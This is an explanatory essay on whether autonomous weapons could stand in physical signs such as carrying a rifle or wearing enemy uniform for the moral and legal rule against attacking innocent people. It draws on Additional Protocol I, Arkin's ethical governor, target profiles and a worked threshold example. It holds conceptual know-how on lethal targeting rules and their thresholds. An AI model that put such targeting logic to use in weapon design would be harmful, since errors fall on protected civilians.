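# Programming Autonomous Weapons to Spare the Innocent by Physical Signs: Weapons, Uniforms and Other Stand-ins for a Moral Rule

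## What does the rule against killing innocent people require, and what is a non-moral proxy for it?

Just war theory is the tradition of moral thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight. One of its oldest rules bans intentionally killing innocent people. A soldier applies that rule by looking at someone and making a judgment. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It can rely only on data from its cameras, radar and other sensors, none of which measures innocence. Some writers have therefore suggested giving the weapon a physical test in place of the moral one, such as firing only at people who are carrying weapons or only at people in enemy uniform.

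Whether a physical sign could stand in for the rule against killing innocent people depends partly on the sign and partly on how much the rule requires, and the rule is more specific than it seems.

### The moral principle and its legal counterpart

Just war theorists call the rule the principle of discrimination, which forbids intentionally attacking anything but a legitimate target. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) lists it as one of the tradition's two central principles. The other is proportionality, which requires that the damage done by an act of war not be excessive relative to the ends that justify it. A physical test for choosing targets addresses only discrimination, because it governs what the weapon aims at. A weapon that applied the test perfectly could still violate proportionality by killing too many bystanders, such as a family living beside an ammunition store.

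Most philosophers treat the principle of discrimination as a constraint, not a target to hit on average. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow traces it to non-consequentialist foundations, meaning reasons that don't reduce to producing the best total outcome. On that view, nobody may deliberately shoot one innocent person even to save two others. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, instead treat discrimination as a valuable goal for the sake of argument, though they concede that this is an idiosyncratic way to put it. If discrimination is a constraint, the weapon violates it each time it targets an innocent person, whereas if it is a goal, each such case only counts toward a total.

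The law of armed conflict has its own version, the rule of distinction. Warring parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and "direct their operations only against military objectives", in the wording that *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes. The wording is that of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. (The United States signed the Protocol and never ratified it, though it accepts the duty to distinguish as binding.)

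The Protocol defines combatants as the members of a party's armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains. The enemy may attack combatants whether they are advancing or asleep. Article 50 defines a civilian only by exclusion, as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related groups, such as certain militias. The Protocol therefore gives engineers no list of civilian features for a machine to detect.

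Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in ...". A farmer who lays a mine in a road loses protection while laying it and regains it afterwards. Someone who works in the factory that made the mine keeps protection, since making weapons contributes to the war only indirectly. Article 41 protects fighters, who are otherwise legitimate targets, once they are hors de combat, or out of the fight. This applies to a fighter who has been captured, has clearly shown an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

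According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, critics doubt that a machine can separate combatants from noncombatants, or combatants it may attack from those who are hors de combat. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the critics misunderstand the legal principle, which requires that combatants "not make civilians the object of attack". That duty falls on people, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* makes the same point about language models, which can neither obey nor violate the law of war because its targeting obligations apply only to human decision-makers. Asking whether an autonomous weapon would break the rule therefore means asking whether the people who build and deploy it would break the rule by doing so.

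### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The most cited, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems working under an operator's supervision, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new directive dropped "human" from the phrase "a human operator" in the 2012 version, but also that it defines an operator as a person, so the change made little difference. The wording still has critics, including Tan, who called for an update in July 2026 in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous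 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The word "can" rightly makes the definition depend on what the system is able to do. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) objects to definitions based on the purpose of a deployment, because under them a missile-armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever someone sent it out purely for reconnaissance.

The word "select" can mislead, because people decide and describe beforehand what kind of thing the weapon should attack. The weapon then finds particular instances, such as a certain truck or man. The proposal about physical signs concerns what people put into that description.

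### Two words with no sensor reading

An engineer can express part of the rule "Do not intentionally kill innocent people" in physical terms. A thermal camera can pick out the shape of a person, and killing is a physical event. "Innocent" and "intentionally" are harder to express this way.

On the traditional reading, "innocent" means not engaged in harming, as its Latin root suggests, rather than guiltless. The innocent therefore include a civilian who cheers for atrocities but not a decent conscript who would rather be at home. Other philosophers tie innocence to a person's moral responsibility for an unjust threat, which classifies some people differently. On either account, people who are not innocent are liable to be killed, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the moral right not to be killed. Conduct includes what a person has done, what they are doing now, and often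 why, but a camera records only how they look at that moment.

Legal categories are meant to be easier to apply than moral ones, but they run into the same difficulty. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) works through a case in which a civilian uses an autonomous system against a defined military target in a cyber operation. Although the intent is hostile and the harm is real, the paper's framework for measuring participation classes the act by default with scientific research and weapons production, neither of which makes a civilian lose protection, because its measurements do not distinguish them. According to the paper, measuring more finely how specific an operation the civilian configured would fix this. That may work for computer logs, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for a man crossing a field.

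The treaties also contain purely evaluative words. Article 57 of the Protocol requires parties fighting at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, points out that this rule depends entirely on the word "reasonable", which even fluent speakers struggle to define precisely. Article 41 also relies on an evaluative word, since it protects a person whom an attacker *should*, in the circumstances, recognise as out of the fight.

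The word "intentionally" raises a different problem because it describes the attacker rather than the target. The rule includes it because just war theory distinguishes killing someone on purpose from killing someone as a foreseen side effect of hitting something else, which proportionality sometimes allows. A sensor pointed at the battlefield could not detect the attacker's intention, and the weapon itself probably has none. Skerker and colleagues argue that acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which they doubt machines will have any time soon. The relevant intentions are those of the designers and commanders.

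Anyone turning the rule into a program has to treat "intentionally" and "innocent" separately. The program can mostly drop "intentionally" and instead distinguish the person the weapon selects as its target from people who happen to be nearby, which a machine can do. It has to keep "innocent" in some form, because protecting innocent people is the point of the rule.

### Putting a physical sign in place of the moral condition

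A non-moral proxy is a condition stated without moral terms, such as "is holding a rifle", that a machine checks in place of a moral condition. To use one, designers choose the moral condition, for instance that the person is a legitimate target, find a physical sign that goes with it, and program the weapon to fire only when it detects that sign.

*The Robots of Deon* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, proposes nearly this method. The first step is to take values from the accepted ethics and laws of war, leaving aside what is truly good. The second is to translate those values into behaviour by defining "civilian" and "surrender" in terms the robot's sensors could recognise. The last is ordinary coding. The post also anticipates that enemies would exploit the result, for instance by pretending to surrender in order to get close enough to destroy the machine.

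Translating the moral rule into a proxy means that the weapon only has to follow a simpler kind of rule. Schieman, borrowing from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, describes an imperative as an instruction that pairs a specific condition with a specific action. His purest example is a line from a computing machine's table: if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right. Following that instruction takes no judgment, while following "spare the innocent" takes a great deal.

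Small changes in a rule's wording can change whether the weapon may fire when the evidence is unclear. The blog post's sample rule is "if unarmedhuman = true, then firetokill= false". If the camera's view is too poor for the software to determine whether a man is armed, "unarmedhuman" has not been set to true, and this line does nothing to stop the weapon from firing. A rule that lets the weapon fire only if "armed" is true would stop it in the same situation. Only this second rule fits the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and it still doesn't cover doubt about whether an armed man is a civilian.

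A second problem is that "unarmed" is hardly a proxy in the sample rule, because the rule belongs to someone who thinks it wrong to shoot unarmed people as such. The principle of discrimination, however, protects innocent people whether or not they are armed. A weapon that never shoots unarmed people therefore satisfies the principle only if every armed person is a legitimate target.

### How good the sign has to be

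To state that last condition exactly, let *L* mean "this person is a legitimate target now" and *P* mean "this person shows the sign now". The moral rule is to attack only if *L* is true, and the weapon's rule is to attack only if *P* is true. If *P* implies *L* for every person the weapon meets, at every moment it might fire, then every attack that follows the weapon's rule also follows the moral one. That is, the sign has to be *sufficient* for being a legitimate target.

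The sign does not have to be necessary for being a legitimate target (*L* need not imply *P*). Any number of legitimate targets may never show it, and the weapon will leave them alone. Leaving people alone never breaks the rule, because the rule only prohibits killing innocent people.

The two ways a sign can fail therefore differ morally. A false positive is a person who matches the proxy but whom nobody may attack, while a false negative is a person whom the attacker may attack but who does not match the proxy. A fighter whom the weapon ignores may go on to kill someone, possibly someone innocent. But the rule forbids intentionally causing an innocent person's death, not failing to prevent it.

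A made-up example shows how far this standard is from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a valley has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are enemy fighters and legitimate targets. Sixty of the fighters are holding rifles, and so are 30 of the other 900 people. A weapon that targets anyone holding a rifle would match 90 people, including 30 false positives, and miss 40 fighters. A weapon that uses a sign shown by only five people, all of them fighters, would have no false positives but miss 95 fighters.

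| Sign | Fighters matched | False positives | False negatives | People sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a rifle | 60 | 30 | 40 | 93% |
| The narrower sign | 5 | 0 | 95 | 90.5% |

An engineer who ranked the two signs by the share of people they sort correctly would pick the rifle, but only the narrower sign is acceptable under the moral rule.

A weapon that never fires meets the standard. But an army wants a sign that is sufficient and also appears often enough to be worth the money, and these aims conflict. Choosing where to send the weapon can ease the conflict. *P* has to imply *L* only among the people the weapon will encounter, so a sign that would fail in a town might work on the open sea. Skerker and colleagues mention limiting the domain in this way as a near-term answer to worries about discrimination. The time condition is harder to relax, because a man with a rifle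 can lose consciousness in a second and become hors de combat with the rifle still in his hand.

### Where the proposal comes from

Philosophers discuss the idea mainly as a reply to the objection that machines cannot make moral judgments. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the common moral aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections, and this is one of them. They argue that nobody can write moral judgment out as a set of rules. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note that the objection is often about psychological capacities robots are likely to lack, such as empathy.

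Schieman argues that following law is very hard for machines, but he considers the objection that commanders may only need weapons that act in accord with the law, whether or not anything like rule-following goes on inside them. He has some sympathy with this objection. *The Robots of Deon* similarly argues that a killer robot that spares the unarmed is no more ethical than a supermarket door is polite, but that a person in its sights mainly wants to know whether it will shoot. A proxy offers a way to get the right conduct without requiring judgment from the machine, because people make the judgment in advance when they pick the sign.

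Skerker and colleagues use the idea against Sparrow. Sparrow had drawn on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre" to argue that killing in war requires a relationship between persons, which a machine cannot have. They answer that Nagel cared mostly about how violence treats the person on the receiving end. It respects him if it comes in response to something he chose to do, like becoming a combatant, and not because of his ethnicity or because he was in a certain area. A sophisticated weapon could manage that, they suggest, by "only targeting armed personnel or military materiel". (They oppose autonomous weapons anyway, on the ground that soldiers give up their right not to be targeted only to other moral agents.)

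Their example shifts quickly from a person's choice to become a combatant to the fact that the person is armed, which a camera might detect. On their reading of Nagel, the choice is what makes the violence respectful. The reply to Sparrow therefore works only if everyone who is armed has chosen to become a combatant, and some people carry rifles without having joined any war.

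## How would a weapon check a proxy before it fires?

A weapon that fires only at people with rifles has to turn camera data into a decision to shoot, and its designers must specify each step in advance. Any step can introduce errors, and only some of them come from poor sensors.

### From sensor to force

Richard Moyes laid out the basic sequence in *Target Profiles* (2019), a paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, a mechanism or computer analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions, without anyone looking at the data first. The commander chooses a type of target, and the sensor data determine where and when the force lands, whereas with an ordinary gun or artillery shell the commander chooses the place and time.

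Moyes calls the conditions a target profile. His simplest example is the landmine, which needs no computer. The pressure plate is the sensor, a spring that gives way under enough weight does the analysis, and the explosion is the force. The whole profile of a common anti-personnel mine is "weight greater than 10kg". For an anti-vehicle mine, the figure is about 150 kg.

Many things besides soldiers weigh more than 10 kg, and the plate responds to a goat or a handcart as readily as to a person. The things that match the profile therefore only partly overlap with the things its designers meant to hit. Raising the threshold to 150 kg narrows the profile, but a school bus would still match it.

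In his diagram of the two sets, Moyes labels the intended targets of an anti-personnel mine "people". By that definition, it is a mistake if a goat sets off the mine but not if a child does, although the moral rule makes the child's death a far worse mistake. Designers could therefore close the gap between profile and intention completely and still violate the principle of discrimination, because the intended targets include civilians.

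More recent profiles use the heat shape of a tank, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile. Some fit well, since few other objects will match the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship. But Moyes calls a profile "always only an approximation of intent", and mismatches between profile and intent show up more often the longer a weapon stays active and the more things it encounters.

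A commander who uses a crude profile therefore has to know what else matches it. Suppose a missile homes in on the heat of vehicle engines and gets one shot. If five army trucks and fifteen civilian cars are driving through the area, and the missile is equally likely to meet any of them, it has a three in four chance of hitting a civilian car. If it does, its sensor has still worked correctly, because the car has a hot engine. This is a proxy error, in which the weapon senses the sign correctly but makes a mistake because the sign doesn't establish what the object is. Mistaking a spade for a rifle would be a sensing error, a mistake about whether the sign is present.

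### The ethical governor

A landmine's analysis stage is a spring. In 2009 the roboticists Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, working at Georgia Tech with US Army money, published a design for a much more elaborate one, called an ethical governor. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe bounds. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the work by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the governor as a "bolt-on component". It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the software issues a command to fire, the governor either passes it on or replaces it with a harmless command, usually to do nothing.

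The governor works from a stored list of constraints. Each constraint has a set of fields, and the designers filled them in as follows for a rule about cultural landmarks:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A sentence on the ban on attacking religious, artistic and scientific buildings |
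| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` |

The design also gives each constraint a classification, such as discrimination or proportionality, which sets the order in which the software checks the constraints. The software evaluates only the logical form of each one. The origin and descriptions, which include the reason for protecting places such as cemeteries and churches, are for people who may want to know why the weapon did or didn't fire.

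The design keeps constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory and requires two separate permissions to change them. For each mission, it also stores constraints in short-term memory from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces in a particular operation may or must use force.

For each possible target, the perception software must give the governor a pair (*p*, *λ*), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" and *λ* is the software's certainty about that class. Someone sets a threshold *τ* for each class before the mission. If *λ* reaches *τ*, the software records that it has discriminated the target. It also records other true-or-false statements, such as whether the target is inside a designated kill zone or close to a medical facility. The governor's logical tests use only these statements, so they treat a target that barely reached the threshold exactly like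 one that cleared it easily.

The governor's main loop runs only while a person has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then goes through these steps:

1. The software tests whether it has sufficiently discriminated the target. If it hasn't, the weapon holds fire, and the robot may move to get a better look.
2. It tests every active prohibition. A single true one blocks the shot.
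3. It tests the obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. At least one has to be true.
4. It searches for a way to attack that keeps collateral damage acceptable.
5. If the search succeeds, a component called the lethality permitter lets the weapon fire.

Step 3 is stricter than the law. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should kill only when its orders require it to, and that permission alone is not enough. When any step blocks the shot, the governor sends a suppression message to the permitter and reports the reason to the planning software, which can look for another course of action. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

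Missing information has opposite effects in steps 1 and 2. If the software cannot determine whether a man is a combatant, step 1 stops the shot, but if it cannot determine that he is standing next to a shrine, the landmark prohibition evaluates to false and step 2 allows the shot. Moyes raises a related legal objection, that giving weapons a list of signs of protected status to look for undercuts the legal presumption of civilian status because it makes civilians responsible for displaying one.

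The search in step 4 starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software checks each position from which it could release that weapon, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" (casualties and damage to buildings) for the rest. It keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it holds fire. The prototype graded importance from 1 to 5, accepting no collateral damage at grade 1, a low level at grade 2, and even a high level at grade 5. The designers made up these values for the demonstration, along with the weapon statistics. In those statistics, a chain gun has a 2% chance of stopping a small convoy and endangers bystanders within a foot, while a guided bomb has a 90% chance and endangers them within 2,000 feet.

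### What the simulations tested

The designers ran the governor on a simulated armed drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral inside the kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the attack. The designers loosely modelled the scenario on a 2006 news report that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

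In the other scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The orders require an attack. The governor searches for a release point from which a guided bomb would damage neither building. When it finds one, it allows the strike, although the people in the taxi may die. Since the bomb is not aimed at the taxi, the case falls under the principle of proportionality rather than discrimination.

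Both runs showed that the logic gives the intended output when its input is correct. This is a useful result, because a program can easily misapply its own rules. But each scenario begins after the drone has correctly identified the enemy, and neither includes a civilian whom the software mistakes for a fighter. The funeral case looks most like a test of moral restraint, but its outcome depends on the people being at a cemetery, which can be marked on a map. If the software mistook civilian mourners in an open field for fighters, the landmark rule would not protect them.

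Arkin and his colleagues called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research. In the later account, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner conceded that it was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected robots eventually to do it better than people. A 2014 policy commission on drones, whose members included retired senior RAF officers, was less hopeful. Its chair recalls in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that the commission concluded that, with the machine learning of the day, nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations.

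Trained classifiers have improved enormously since then, but the assumption covers more than seeing accurately. "Combatant" is a status, and the perception software can assign it only from physical signs. The software uses those signs as a proxy for being a legitimate target when it sets `TargetDiscriminated`. The governor's rules take that value as given, so none of the constraints can check the proxy.

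### One decision, traced through

To see what that word might contain, take a rule that a designer could plausibly write: fire only at armed people in enemy uniform who are not surrendering. Let *A* stand for "is armed", *U* for "is wearing enemy uniform" and *S* for "is surrendering". The rule is then:

`FIRE = A AND U AND NOT S`

The software never has *A*, *U* or *S* themselves. It has a certainty for each, which it compares with a threshold to get "true" or "false". Suppose a man steps out from behind a wall at dusk, with a rifle in one hand and the other hand half raised. (All the numbers here are invented.)

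| Condition | Certainty | Threshold for "true" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: armed | 0.97 | 0.95 | True |
| *U*: enemy uniform | 0.93 | 0.90 | True |
| *S*: surrendering | 0.12 | 0.90 | False |

Since *S* is false, NOT *S* is true, and so is the whole rule. In the governor's terms, the software has discriminated its target. If there is no hospital or shrine nearby, the orders for this zone require attacks on enemy infantry, and the search in step 4 finds a shot that would hit nobody else, the weapon fires.

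The three thresholds aren't equally strict, though they look it. A high threshold for counting a man as armed makes the weapon less likely to shoot him, but a high threshold for counting him as surrendering makes it more likely to. With the setting in the table, it would shoot someone the software rated 89% likely to be surrendering. Lowering the surrender threshold to 0.10 would save the man at the wall, because a certainty of 0.12 would then count as surrendering. It would also spare many fighters who had merely lifted an arm, which an army might not accept.

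Passing three separate tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the certainties are accurate and independent, the chance that this man is armed, in enemy uniform and not surrendering is 0.97 × 0.93 × 0.88, or about 79%. There is roughly a one in five chance that at least one of the three is false, even though every test in the table came out in favour of firing.

Perfect sensors would remove that doubt, but they wouldn't help him if a wound had put him hors de combat, because the rule does not mention wounds.

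### Where people made the moral choices

Before the man steps out from behind the wall, people have made every moral choice that bears on whether he lives. They have decided that a rifle and a uniform are enough to mark a legitimate target, and that the weapon should check for surrender but not for wounds.

Someone also chose the 0.90 threshold, and this choice is the easiest to mistake for an engineering decision. An engineer can measure how many people a weapon would wrongly shoot and how many fighters it would miss at different thresholds, but can't determine from those measurements which results are acceptable. If discrimination is a constraint, it isn't obvious that any threshold short of certainty is acceptable for a machine that picks out individuals to kill, although soldiers also have to act without certainty.

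Arkin, Wagner and Duncan saw that the governor depends on such choices and tried to record who made them. One person formulates the rules of engagement, another translates them into logical form, and both carry "great responsibility" for the result. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, then presents a mission's obligations to the operator one at a time. The operator has to accept each one, read any prohibition that has changed since training, and type their name. Two people have to separately authorise an override that makes the weapon fire against a prohibition, but one person can stop a shot immediately. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan add that it may be wise to leave out the override that allows prohibited fire.

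This arrangement makes it easier to find out who is to blame. It does less to improve the choices, because an operator can tick the box beside a badly chosen sign just as easily. In the feasibility test, one of the experimenters played a naive user, and the program passed by displaying the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not measure whether reading them changed anyone's decision.

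Designers also have to choose how much a past mistake should count. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe another component, the ethical adaptor, which compares the damage after each strike with the governor's estimate. If the damage is significantly worse, the program adds to a running total that they call guilt, though they say the robot feels nothing. As the total rises, the program switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. In their scenario, the drone drops a bomb after estimating that no civilians will die, but two do. They chose the weights in the calculation arbitrarily, for illustration. An important mission reduces the guilt that each mistake adds, through a multiplier between 0 and 1. Setting that multiplier means taking a moral position on how far military importance excuses civilian deaths.

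### What became of rule-based governors

The ethical governor itself is now historical, but systems still use its basic arrangement, a separate checker that can block what the rest of the machine proposes. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) traces the approaches that followed Arkin's design, from "consequence engines", which simulate the results of each possible action and filter out the harmful ones, to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program follows its specification. *Formal Raising* (2026) extends verification to an AI system's entire development. Such proofs can only show that a system follows a specified policy. A proof about the rule in the worked example could establish that the weapon never fires when the certainty of surrender is above the threshold, but not that armed people in uniform are legitimate targets.

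Much of the recent work concerns machines that are not supposed to hurt anyone. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes nine rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients with their diet and exercises. Each rule has the form "if … then … unless …", and a later "unless" takes priority over an earlier one. For example, if a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, unless it has already done so, and further exceptions lead up to calling a nurse. The checker worked in simulation and on a real robot and added almost no delay, so speed is not much of an obstacle to checking rules of this kind before each action. The stakes are much lower than for a weapon, though, because a robot that misreads a tired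 patient may nag someone who needs a rest, and the patient can say so.

Other researchers keep the separate checker but don't try to write all the rules beforehand. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) say that a purely rule-based system needs a fixed set of rules that already captures the full moral complexity of its setting, which designers can hardly provide. Their design, illustrated with a chatbot therapist, has one module that works out which types of action are permissible, another that pursues the goal, and a guard that enforces the limits. A human adviser or committee corrects the first module case by case and gives a reason each time. This method is attractive for a chatbot, but with a weapon, some of the corrections would come after it had killed the wrong person, unless the advisers could work entirely from simulated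 cases.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor for a robot arm that uses a language model instead of hand-written conditions. The model reads a description of each task, and the governor combines the model's estimate that the task is unsafe with two measures of how its probabilities are spread, using weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the total is below a threshold *τ*, the arm carries out the task; otherwise it moves to a safe position. People still set the weights and the threshold. The model classified about 73% of cases correctly and missed roughly a third of the ethically risky ones (419 of 1,285).

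Batzorig and colleagues move further from Arkin's design. Their checker gives each violation a penalty based on its severity, with no outright prohibitions, and searches for the smallest change to the machine's plan that reduces the penalty. This suits norms that allow for degrees, such as keeping a comfortable distance from people. It fits badly with a constraint against killing the innocent, because unless the designers set the penalty high enough, the checker will leave part of a violation in place whenever removing it would require too large a change to the plan. Arkin's older, cruder governor was closer to the moral rule on this point, because its prohibitions blocked the shot no matter how valuable the target was.

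People are still proposing military versions of the idea too. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose writing an AI agent's legal authority as executable clauses that software evaluates before each action, and they extend the proposal to military mission plans. They title one part of their discussion "Judgment written in advance", which also fairly describes the governor.

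The checks used in actual combat aircraft have so far been narrower. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes American firms turning the law of war into technical safeguards such as geofences and abort mechanisms. Independent monitors keep Shield AI's Hivemind, software that flew an uncrewed fighter in tests in February 2026, within predefined safety limits. According to Mako, Hivemind and its rival, Anduril's Lattice, only propose attacks, and a human operator must authorise any use of lethal force.

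## Does carrying a weapon or wearing a uniform show that a person may be attacked?

In the worked example, a rifle and an enemy uniform were enough to mark a man as a target, provided he wasn't surrendering. These signs are sensible choices, since most soldiers show both and most civilians show neither. But the moral rule requires the signs to be sufficient, not just well correlated, so any kind of person who shows them and whom nobody may attack is a counterexample.

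Suppose the weapon's sensors are perfect. The weapon never mistakes a spade for a rifle or a postman's jacket for a soldier's tunic, so any remaining mistakes are proxy errors. Suppose also that the law of armed conflict determines who is a legitimate target, since its criteria are more definite than those of moral philosophy.

### Armed people who are not fighting

Many people in war zones carry guns for reasons largely unrelated to the war. A herder has a rifle to keep off wolves and thieves, and a hunter has one to feed his family. *Robots and respect* adds that in many places where wars are fought, men carry weapons as a matter of honour. All of these people are civilians under Articles 50 and 51 of Additional Protocol I. They keep their protection until they take a direct part in hostilities, and carrying a gun does not count as doing so. Even the ethicist Nathan Wood, who defends autonomous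 weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that in failed states and civil wars fighters and civilians may look the same and carry the same arms.

Police officers also carry weapons and wear uniforms, but they count as civilians unless their government has made them part of its armed forces, in which case Article 43 requires it to notify the other side. An officer's status can therefore change without any change in him that a camera could record.

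Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* imagines a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could understand her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed people. Perfect sensors would weaken the example, because they could tell a toy from a firearm. But if the children had picked up their father's real rifle, the weapon would correctly detect a firearm and still select a child as a target.

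In their chapter *Robotic Warfare* (2012), Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello discussed moving robots from battlefields without civilians into places where people live. In their examples from such places, the same object or movement can be hostile or harmless depending on what someone means by it. Telling fighters from civilians there often requires working out people's intentions, which Guarini and Bello thought machines were poorly equipped to do.

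### Uniformed people whom the enemy must spare

A uniform seems a better sign than a weapon, because people rarely wear an army's uniform without belonging to the army. But the law protects some members of an army from attack.

Article 24 of the First Geneva Convention protects full-time army medics and the chaplains attached to the forces. They wear the same uniform as other troops, and Article 22 allows medics to carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients. *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note by the British organisation Article 36, points out that medics keep their protection even if they carry light weapons and don't wear the red cross or another distinctive emblem, since the emblem only signals that protection. A medic who has lost his armband may look exactly like any other soldier with a pistol, and only his job distinguishes him.

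Article 41 of the Protocol protects soldiers who are hors de combat, even though they are still in uniform. They include captured soldiers and unconscious ones, who may still have rifles strapped across their chests. Wounds are not a reliable sign of this status either. As Wood stresses, the law protects a wounded soldier only if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself, so one who is bleeding badly but still shooting remains a legitimate target.

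Article 42 may be the clearest counterexample. It forbids attacking people while they are parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but doesn't extend this protection to airborne troops. A pilot who has bailed out and a paratrooper on his way to a battle may both be armed and in uniform, but the law treats them differently because of why they jumped.

### Legitimate targets who show neither sign

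The signs also miss people who may lawfully be attacked. Article 44 obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Some fighters do neither, but they may still lawfully be attacked.

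Other people take part in the fighting without a weapon. According to Wood, keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies to combat units can all amount to direct participation, yet all are hard to detect. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 3)*, thinks a civilian who aims a gun at a soldier has clearly lost protection from attack, but he is unsure about someone who acts as a spotter, brings ammunition from a depot or repairs an enemy jeep. He also asks whether the answers would be the same in a desert as in a city. People often disagree about these cases, so perfect sensors alone would not resolve them.

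Timing also makes these signs less reliable. Suppose a farmer fires at a patrol, hides his rifle and walks home. In its 2009 guidance on direct participation, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts the return from an attack as part of the attack, so on that view he is a legitimate target on the road and a civilian again once he is back at work. If his neighbour has a continuous combat role in an armed group, the neighbour remains a legitimate target even while hoeing beans. For much of the day, both men are unarmed and look alike.

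Like all false negatives, these omissions don't break the moral rule. But they make the weapon less useful, so an army will be tempted to loosen the test.

### "Armed or uniformed" against "armed and uniformed"

Designers could combine the two signs in a looser rule, which lets the system fire at anyone who is armed or in enemy uniform, or a stricter one, which requires both. The table applies both rules to the cases above, still assuming perfect sensing. Article numbers refer to Additional Protocol I unless marked GC I (the First Geneva Convention). The police officer's row assumes that the program doesn't count a police uniform as an enemy uniform.

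| Person | Legitimate target? | Provision | "Armed or uniformed" | "Armed and uniformed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herder with a rifle | No | Arts 50, 51 | Fires | Holds fire |
| Police officer with a pistol, not part of the armed forces | No | Arts 43, 50 | Fires | Holds fire |
| Unarmed army chaplain | No | GC I, Art. 24 | Fires | Holds fire |
| Captured soldier, disarmed | No | Art. 41 | Fires | Holds fire |
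| Surrendering soldier, rifle thrown away | No | Art. 41 | Fires | Holds fire |
| Surrendering soldier, rifle still on his back | No | Art. 41 | Fires | Fires |
| Unconscious soldier, rifle strapped to him | No | Art. 41 | Fires | Fires |
| Army medic with a pistol | No | GC I, Arts 22, 24 | Fires | Fires |
| Rifleman advancing | Yes | Arts 43, 48 | Fires | Fires |
| Soldier asleep, rifle out of reach | Yes | Arts 43, 48 | Fires | Holds fire |
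| Fighter in civilian clothes, attacking with a rifle | Yes | Arts 44, 51 | Fires | Holds fire |
| Unarmed lookout in civilian clothes | Yes, while taking part | Art. 51 | Holds fire | Holds fire |

Under the looser "or" rule, the weapon fires at all eight people whom the law protects. Under the stricter "and" rule, it spares five of them, including every civilian, but it also fails to attack two lawful targets, the sleeping soldier and the fighter in civilian clothes. That is a large improvement, and a designer who has to choose between the two rules should choose "and".

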